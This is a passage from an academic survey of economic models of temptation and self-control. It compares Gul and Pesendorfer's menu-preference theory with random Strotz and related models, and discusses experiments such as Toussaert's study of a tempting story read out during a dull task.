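Gul and Pesendorfer's agent maximizes *u* + *v*, so she skips dessert whether or not the large slice is available. Suppose instead that her self-control cost is half the square of the temptation utility she gives up. If only the small slice is available, skipping dessert has a cost of 2 and leaves her with a net utility of 6, which is more than the 5 she would get from eating the slice. If the large slice is also available, skipping dessert has a cost of 8 and leaves her with 0. Eating the small slice then has a cost of 2 and leaves her with 3, so she chooses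 it as a compromise.

The large slice has changed her choice between the other two options, even though she doesn't eat it. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard consistency condition. Under this axiom, an agent who chooses one option when another is available never chooses the second and rejects the first from a different menu that contains both.

Independence fails with the same numbers. The agent gets 0 from a menu with only the large slice, and also 0 from a menu that lets her choose between the large slice and no dessert. Independence requires the two menus to remain equally good when each is mixed equally with a commitment to no dessert. The first mixture commits her to an even chance of the large slice and is worth 4. The second also lets her refuse that chance. Refusing means giving up only 2 units of temptation utility instead of 4, so the self-control cost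 is 2 instead of 8, and the mixture is worth 6.

Noor and Takeoka keep completeness, transitivity, continuity and set betweenness, but relax independence. They require it only for commitments to single options, and a version of it for whether one option tempts another.

Noor and Takeoka (2015), in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, explain the choice of the small slice differently. The sight of a large slice may trigger a craving that weakens the dieter's self-control in general. In this model, the self-control cost is the temptation utility she gives up, multiplied by a factor ψ that rises with the strongest temptation on the menu. If ψ is 1 when the small slice is the strongest temptation and 2 when the large slice is, she again skips dessert on the shorter menu and takes the small slice on the longer one. Refusing the small slice for no dessert and refusing the large slice for the small one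 both mean giving up 2 units of temptation utility. Each refusal costs 2 in the convex model, but the second costs 4 in the menu-dependent model.

The later paper relaxes both independence and the weak axiom of revealed preference, and uses both the ranking of menus and choices from them as data. Noor and Takeoka support it with an experiment by List in which "dictators" had $10 and recipients had $5. When dictators could give away up to $5, the average gift was $1. When they could also take $1 from the recipient, few did, but the average gift fell to zero. Noor and Takeoka suggest that the option to take money strengthened the temptation to be selfish. It may also have changed the dictators' view of what counted as fair, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about self-control.

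Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2019), in *Willpower and compromise effect*, replace the cost of self-control with a limit on it. Their agent has a fixed stock of willpower and picks the best option it allows. With a stock of 3, the dieter can give up 2 units of temptation utility but not 4, so she makes the same choices as before. This is an extreme case of convex costs, in which resistance is free up to the limit and impossible beyond it. They infer the limit from the agent's ranking of single options and her later choices, without using menus of lotteries.

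In both of Noor and Takeoka's models, mixing two options with a third never changes which of the two is more tempting. Payró (2025), in *Mixture-betweenness*, describes an investor for whom it does, because she fears missing out only when the stakes are high. With small sums, a risky investment does not tempt her away from a safe one, so she has no use for commitment. If both options also carry a large chance of a high-stakes investment, the riskier one becomes tempting and she wants to exclude it.

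Payró notes that Dekel and colleagues, Stovall and Kopylov all keep independence, which rules this investor out. Payró keeps set betweenness but weakens independence to mixture-betweenness. If A ≻ B, any mixture of the two menus must rank strictly between them, and if A ∼ B, any mixture must be equally good. The axiom does not restrict how A and B rank once each is mixed with a third menu. In the resulting model, the temptation utility of each option depends on the overall value of the menu. Suppose salad (s) has a commitment utility of 1, cake (c) has 0, and the cost of resisting cake equals γ, the value of the menu {s,c}. Then γ = 1 − γ, so the menu is worth ½.

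Payró also cites evidence that people in economic hardship find temptation easier to resist because their pressing needs become more salient. For them, higher stakes would weaken temptation, the opposite of the investor's case. The model allows both effects, so it cannot predict which will occur without further assumptions.

Dekel and colleagues offer a partial defence of independence. A dieter might want the menu to include a lottery between salad and cake, because it would give her a chance of cake with less guilt than ordering it. Independence requires her to be indifferent to this addition. They reply that she seems to care about how she decides, which goes beyond being tempted. This reply does not address the dessert example, where only the strength of the temptation matters.

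Dropping independence also makes temptation harder to measure. In the original model, commitment utility *u* and temptation utility *v* share one scale, but in the general version of Noor and Takeoka's 2010 model an analyst can rescale each separately. Comparing a difference in *v* with a difference in *u* is then meaningless, although the self-control cost is still in units of *u*.

### Does removing a temptation make the agent better off?

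Gul and Pesendorfer claim that their agent is "unambiguously better off" without temptations that she would not have chosen in advance, whereas in Strotz's model it is usually unclear whether the agent is better off, because her selves conflict. But an agent who always gives in to temptation behaves exactly like Strotz's agent, so whether the claim holds for her depends on how we interpret her behavior.

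Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, questions the assumption that the agent feels no temptation when she chooses a menu. A dieter may find a restaurant tempting because it serves cake. If she chooses that restaurant over one that serves only salad, an observer will conclude that she does not want to commit, when temptation has kept her from committing. Noor compares her to alcoholics and heroin addicts who say they want treatment but do not take the drugs that would help them abstain.

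In Noor's model, future consumption also tempts the agent, so even her ranking of singleton menus can differ from her view of what is best. The pull of temptation weakens with delay faster than her concern for what is best. Suppose salad has *u* = 3 and *v* = 0, cake has *u* = 0 and *v* = 4, and each day of delay multiplies the relative weight of temptation by 0.8. When she commits today to tomorrow's lunch, salad is worth 3 and cake is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so she commits to cake. An observer who inferred *u* from this choice would wrongly conclude that she thinks cake is better for her.

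If lunch is two days away, cake is worth only 0.64 × 4 = 2.56, and she commits to salad. Noor therefore proposes to infer what the agent thinks best from choices between increasingly delayed options. He draws on experiments in which people take $20 now over $30 in a month, but prefer $30 in two months to $20 in one. In Noor's model, as the delay grows, the choices converge to the same commitment utility that Gul and Pesendorfer would obtain from an agent free of temptation. The objection therefore concerns the data they use more than their formula. Noor's method is also limited, because an observer can see only choices with finite delays and must assume that delay improves the agent's judgement.

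Doubt can distort the choice of menu too. *Commitments and Weak Resolve* (Kopylov and Noor, 2016) describes a gambler who would rather see a film than gamble to excess. But she tells herself that a little gambling will do no harm, goes to the casino, and gambles to excess. The corresponding ranking at lunch is {s,c} ≻ {s} ≻ {c}, even though the diner always eats the cake.

One case of Kopylov and Noor's model adds two attractions to a menu's true value: the highest *u* on the menu, which reflects the agent's good intentions, and the highest *v*. With the same utilities for salad and cake, the true values of {s}, {s,c} and {c} are 3, 0 and 0. Adding the attractions gives 6, 7 and 4. Her ranking of the singleton menus still shows that she thinks salad is best, but she picks the menu with both dishes and eats the cake. To recover the true values, they add an earlier stage at which she sees her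 future choices clearly. Noor's earlier objection also applies to this stage, because an observer would need to know that she was free of temptation when she made those choices.

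## Self-control costs or expected lapses: what theory and experiments can separate

Strotz's agent, who never resists temptation, is a limiting case of Gul and Pesendorfer's. Suppose salad has *u* = 3 and *v* = 0, while cake has *u* = 0 and is slightly more tempting, with *v* = d. If *v* is multiplied by a constant k, resisting the cake costs kd. The agent resists as long as kd is below 3, and the value of the menu {s,c} falls from 3 to 0 as d rises from 0 to 3/k. A larger k narrows this range. In the limit, the value drops from 3 to 0 as soon as the cake is any more tempting than the salad, and the agent always eats the more tempting dish.

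This sudden drop violates the continuity axiom. To include agents who never resist, Gul and Pesendorfer replace the axiom with three weaker conditions:

- Upper semi-continuity: the menus that are at least as good as A form a closed set.
- Lower von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, some mixture of A and C is strictly better than B.
- Lower singleton continuity: the options that are no better than *x* as commitments form a closed set.

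Upper semi-continuity also determines how she expects to choose between two equally tempting dishes. If a series of cakes approaches salad in temptation but each cake is still less tempting, she would eat the salad every time, so each menu of salad and one of these cakes is as good as {s}. The menu with an equally tempting cake must then also be at least as good as {s}, so she expects to choose the salad.

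By Theorem 3, a ranking satisfies these conditions and the other three axioms if and only if it fits either the self-control formula or the Strotz model. If the agent exercises self-control at even one pair of options, the self-control formula holds for all menus. If she never does, every pair is as good as one of its two options alone, which reveals which option tempts her more. For example, if {s} ≻ {s,c} ∼ {c}, the cake tempts her more.

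In 2004, Gul and Pesendorfer extended the theory to an infinite horizon. Each period, the agent chooses what to consume now and which menu to take into the next period. Present consumption tempts her, so she bears a self-control cost when she saves money she could spend today. *Temptation and Taxation* (Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith, 2010) uses a version in which a more impatient plan tempts her. As the strength of temptation goes to infinity, her behavior approaches that of an agent with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, who gives the present extra weight over all later dates but otherwise discounts at a constant rate. The weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.65 in the earlier example of cake and salad have this form.

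### One ranking of menus, different lunches

By Theorem 3, a Strotz agent who knows how tempted she will be cannot have the ranking {s} ≻ {s,c} ≻ {c}, but one who is unsure can. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, study the random Strotz model, in which the agent is uncertain about her later tastes and values a menu by the average commitment utility of what she expects to choose from it. They prove that every ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits a random Strotz model.

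Suppose salad has *u* = 3 and *v* = 0, and cake has *u* = 0 and *v* = 2. In the matching random Strotz model, the later self maximizes *v* + θ*u*, where θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and a higher θ means a weaker temptation. At lunch, salad scores 3θ and cake scores 2, so the agent eats salad if θ is above ⅔, which happens with probability ⅓. The menu {s,c} is therefore worth ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 0 = 1. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent also values the menu at 1, as calculated earlier, but she always eats salad, whereas the random Strotz agent eats cake with probability ⅔.

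The two values agree for every menu. Let H(θ) be the highest value of *v* + θ*u* on the menu. Then H(0) is the highest *v* and H(1) is the highest *u* + *v*, so Gul and Pesendorfer's formula equals H(1) − H(0). As θ rises, H rises at a rate equal to the commitment utility of the option she would choose at that θ. The rise from θ = 0 to θ = 1 is therefore the average commitment utility of her choices, which is the random Strotz value. In the example, H stays at 2 until θ reaches ⅔, then rises to 3 at θ = 1.

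Bénabou and Pycia's agent also eats the cake two times in three. Dekel and Lipman explain such lapses by uncertainty about how strong temptation will be, and they use the same distribution of its strength for every menu.

Not every random Strotz agent has a counterpart with self-control costs. If she is certain of her temptation, the value of a menu can jump, which Gul and Pesendorfer's formula does not allow. Dekel and Lipman show that the strength of temptation has to vary smoothly enough to remove the jumps. The strength need not be uniform between 0 and 1, but if it is not, the counterpart may also be unsure what will tempt her.

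Such an agent can fit the same ranking in many ways. Suppose she has an even chance of each of these temptation utilities:

| | Salad | Cake |
|---|---|---|
| Strong temptation | 0 | 4 |
| Weak temptation | 3 | 4 |

Under the strong temptation, she eats the cake and gets 0. Under the weak one, she eats the salad at a self-control cost of 1 and gets 2. The menu {s,c} is again worth 1. Three agents with identical rankings of menus therefore behave quite differently at lunch:

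| | Chance of eating salad | Self-control cost when she does | Value of {s,c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control, known temptation | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Self-control, uncertain temptation | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Random Strotz | ⅓ | 0 | 1 |

If we assume the random Strotz model, the menu ranking determines how likely each later taste is. But we cannot use the ranking to decide whether to assume that model.

### Adding the later choice

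We can separate the two explanations by observing what the agent eats as well as how she ranks menus. Suppose she eats salad from {s,c} one time in three. A random Strotz agent is indifferent between this menu and committing to a lottery with a one-third chance of salad, because she cares only about what she eats. An agent with self-control costs prefers the lottery, which gives her the same chance of each dish without the effort of resisting.

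Dekel and Lipman's Theorem 5 generalizes this comparison. It covers a random Strotz agent and an agent with self-control costs, possibly with uncertain temptations, who choose from every menu with the same probabilities and rank single options the same way. Whenever the random Strotz agent strictly prefers committing to some option on a menu over keeping the whole menu, the other agent does too. If the agent with self-control costs is ever tempted, there are also menus at which only she wants to commit.

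The theorem assumes that she correctly anticipates her choices. It also uses the probabilities of those choices, but an experimenter often sees each person choose only once. An experiment can partly address this problem by asking people what they expect to do.

### A tempting story during a dull task

Self-control costs and expected lapses have different implications for policy. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, gives the example of a smoking ban in public places. On either account, a ban can help smokers who are trying to quit. If resisting is costly, it also helps former smokers who would not have smoked even without the ban. To identify such people, a researcher has to find people who want a temptation removed, leave it in place, and see who resists.

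Toussaert did this with 120 subjects at New York University. Each wrote down a strange or incredible event from their life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The experimenter then read it in front of them and looked surprised, to make them curious. Their main task was to watch a four-digit number that changed every second and, at five random moments, enter the last number they had seen. Each correct answer earned $2. Subjects who read the story during the task could earn money on only four of the five prompts.

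Before the task, subjects ranked three menus containing one or both of the options *n* (not reading the story) and *r* (reading it). The menu {n} removed access to the story, {r} guaranteed it, and {n,r} let them decide during the task. With probability one half, a subject received {n,r} whatever her ranking. Otherwise, a lottery assigned her a menu, with better chances for those she had ranked higher. Toussaert could therefore observe some subjects facing a choice they had wanted to avoid.

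Indifferent subjects had no strict incentive to report indifference in the ranking, so Toussaert also asked what subjects would offer to move up one place in their ranking. Some could offer up to 50 cents and others up to ten extra minutes of work. The second column of figures below reclassifies subjects by whether they would offer anything.

| Ranking | By ranking alone | After willingness to pay |
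|---|---|---|
| Self-control: {n} ≻ {n,r} ≻ {r} | 35.8% | 23.3% |
| Expecting to give in: {n} ≻ {n,r} ∼ {r} | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| No temptation: {n} ∼ {n,r} ≻ {r} | 9.2% | 30.0% |
| Flexibility: {n,r} ranked strictly first | 34.2% | about 17% |
| Guilt: {n} ≻ {r} ≻ {n,r} | 6.7% | 8.3% |

There are 13 possible rankings, so random answers would put about 7.7% of subjects in each. The self-control ranking was far more common than that on both measures. The ranking a Strotz agent with a known temptation would give was less common than that. The guilt ranking was about as common as chance would produce, so it is weak evidence that anyone felt guilty. Many subjects wanted flexibility, which violates set betweenness, but only about half of them remained in that group once Toussaert took willingness to pay into account.

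Eighty-seven subjects faced the choice, and 16 read the story. Only one of the 27 whose ranking showed self-control read it, compared with 25% of the others. After the reclassification, one of 16 self-control types read it, compared with 21% of the others, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Self-control types rarely gave in under either classification, but the evidence that they differed from the other subjects depends on which classification we use.

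### Could a small risk of giving in explain it?

A random Strotz agent could give the self-control ranking if she thought she might read the story. Toussaert therefore measured subjects' expectations of themselves indirectly, by offering them $2 for correctly guessing what someone with the same ranking would do. Only one of the 43 self-control types guessed that the other person would read the story. But when Toussaert asked about their own behaviour, without a reward for accuracy, only 28 of the 43 said they were "very unlikely" to read it. Most of the rest chose "quite unlikely", so they may have had some fear of giving in.

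Willingness to pay to remove the story provides another test. For a random Strotz agent, removal is worth the probability of reading the story times the loss from reading it. For Gul and Pesendorfer's agent who expects to resist, it is worth the self-control cost, *v*(r) − *v*(n), so she should pay more if the story interests her more.

The results fit self-control costs better than expected lapses. Among the 43 self-control types, those interested in the story would pay an average of 20 cents to remove it, and those who were not interested would pay 7 cents. Subjects who were sure they would not read it would pay 15 cents, slightly more than the 13 cents that those who admitted some doubt would pay. Interest still predicted willingness to pay after Toussaert controlled for these beliefs.

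These comparisons rest on few people. With one lapse in 27, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to about 19%. Toussaert also estimated how much money each self-control type could expect to lose by facing the choice. On average, this loss was close to what they would pay to avoid the choice, as random indulgence predicts. Across subjects, the two amounts were virtually unrelated, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a strong relationship.

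Toussaert looked for direct evidence of self-control costs in subjects' task performance. Of those without access to the story, 51.7% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32.2% of those who had the choice. Part of this gap could arise because more productive subjects tended to rank {n} higher, which affected their chances of receiving it. Controlling for each subject's chances of receiving each menu left a gap of about 19 percentage points, which was only marginally significant. On three of four measures of inner conflict, access to the story significantly reduced perfect scores among subjects for whom reading it would have contradicted their earlier preferences or expectations. This suggests that resisting the story took some of their attention, although the sample was too small to measure such effects well.

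The setting may also have made resistance unusually easy. The task lasted 45 minutes and demanded constant attention, the story had an explicit price, and subjects chose their menus less than two hours before the end of the session. A longer wait or a less absorbing task might have produced more lapses. In another study, of a weight-loss challenge, Toussaert found strong demand for lunch plans that excluded unhealthy food. She did not observe what people ate, so that study cannot separate the two explanations.

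### Other temptations

Roy-Chowdhury (2023), in *Temptation to Consume Information*, used the same method online with 662 people and a longer delay. Participants could take a $4 bonus, but for 15% of them, taking it would cut a charity donation by $15. One or two days later, they could pay up to $1 to find out whether their choice had affected the donation. In the first session, they ranked menus that gave them this information, withheld it or let them choose, and had to complete a short task to confirm each strict preference.

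The self-control ranking was again the most common, at 38.4%, and another 10.7% gave the ranking of a Strotz agent who expects to give in. Among those who later faced the choice, 1.9% of the 105 people with the self-control ranking paid for the information, as did 6.9% of the 29 with the Strotz ranking. A sophisticated Strotz agent with that ranking would always have looked. Roy-Chowdhury's explanation is that some of the 29 expected such an unpleasant struggle that they barely preferred keeping the choice to seeing the information, and did not think it worth the effort to confirm a strict preference.

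Roy-Chowdhury used decision time as a measure of self-control costs. People with the self-control ranking took 13 seconds on average, and those who appeared to expect to give in took 18. Among people who had wanted the choice removed, ten more seconds of deliberation predicted a willingness to pay roughly 70% more for its removal. But deliberation may also reflect indecision, since some of the longest times, 22 and 26 seconds, came from groups who had wanted to keep their options open. Among people with the self-control ranking who explained in writing why they wanted to avoid the choice, about half alluded to how unpleasant it would be to face it, and half to the risk of giving in. Several said that an offer of information would prolong their guilt about taking the bonus, which is a reason to avoid a reminder even if the information itself is not tempting.

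Cheating seems to be different. Caliari and Soraperra (2025), in *Dishonesty*, found that only 5% of participants would pay to avoid an opportunity to cheat. Half sought out opportunities to cheat and took them, and another 40% neither sought them nor cheated when they had the chance. Most participants apparently had a settled preference for or against cheating, so self-control costs and expected lapses explain little of their behavior.

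Strotz's account, in which tastes change and the later self wants something else, may be a better description when emotions are involved. *Giving as a self-control problem* (Figueroa, Mol and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 1,400 people could watch or avoid videos before deciding how much to give to charity. An emotional video increased giving, but people avoided it more than unemotional ones. Figueroa and colleagues attribute the avoidance partly to people who foresaw that the video would change how generous they felt and committed themselves to being selfish or altruistic.

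Demand for commitment is often weak once it has a price. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) asked people to allocate real work across dates. As Toussaert reports, 59% of them preferred commitment when it was free, but almost nobody wanted it at 25 cents. Still, people who tended to put work off were more likely to choose a binding commitment, which suggests that some of them foresaw their own lapses. Toussaert's subjects were somewhat more willing to pay, perhaps because her prices started at one cent. She found that 58% of the self-control types would pay something to remove the story.

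### When people misjudge themselves

Separating the two explanations depends on the agent being sophisticated, meaning that she correctly predicts her own choices. Suppose she believes that cake has a temptation utility of 2, when it is really 4. She values {s,c} at 1 because she expects to eat the salad. At lunch, however, *u* + *v* is 4 for cake and 3 for salad, so she eats the cake. An observer who assumed that she was sophisticated would mistake her for a random Strotz agent. Conversely, a random Strotz agent who expects to give in two times in three, but always resists, would look as if she had self-control costs.

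Asking subjects what they expect to do helps detect both mistakes. In Toussaert's experiment, the self-control types mostly expected to resist and did. Other subjects predicted their behavior less accurately, and nearly half of the subjects who read the story had not expected to. Roy-Chowdhury found that people who had seemed untempted in the first session were more interested in the information by the second, so some of them may have underestimated the temptation.

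Naivety also distorts the demand for commitment. If the agent believes that the cake's temptation utility is 1, she will give up only one unit of utility to remove it, although removing it is worth three because she will actually eat the cake. If she expects no temptation at all, she is indifferent between {s} and {s,c}, and her menu choices look like those of a standard agent. Low willingness to pay for commitment can therefore mean that people do not feel temptation or that they do not foresee it. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver have since extended both kinds of model to naive agents.

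People can also commit by mistake. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered contracts for gym attendance in an experiment with 1,248 people. Many accepted and exercised more as a result. But noise in how they valued the contracts and incorrect beliefs about themselves both influenced who signed up, so a person who accepts a commitment may not have correctly identified a temptation.

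Field evidence on who chooses to commit is mixed. Toussaert cites a study of food choices by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, in which people who committed to their advance choices had previously been less likely to switch to unhealthy food. In a workplace study by Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, employees who already went to the gym often tended to be the ones who committed to going. Other studies find that people with less consistent choices commit more, though the relationship is usually weak. If people who rarely lapse are the most eager to commit, they may be avoiding self-control costs. But people with milder self-control problems may also be more aware of them, which could lead them to commit more often even if they had no self-control costs.
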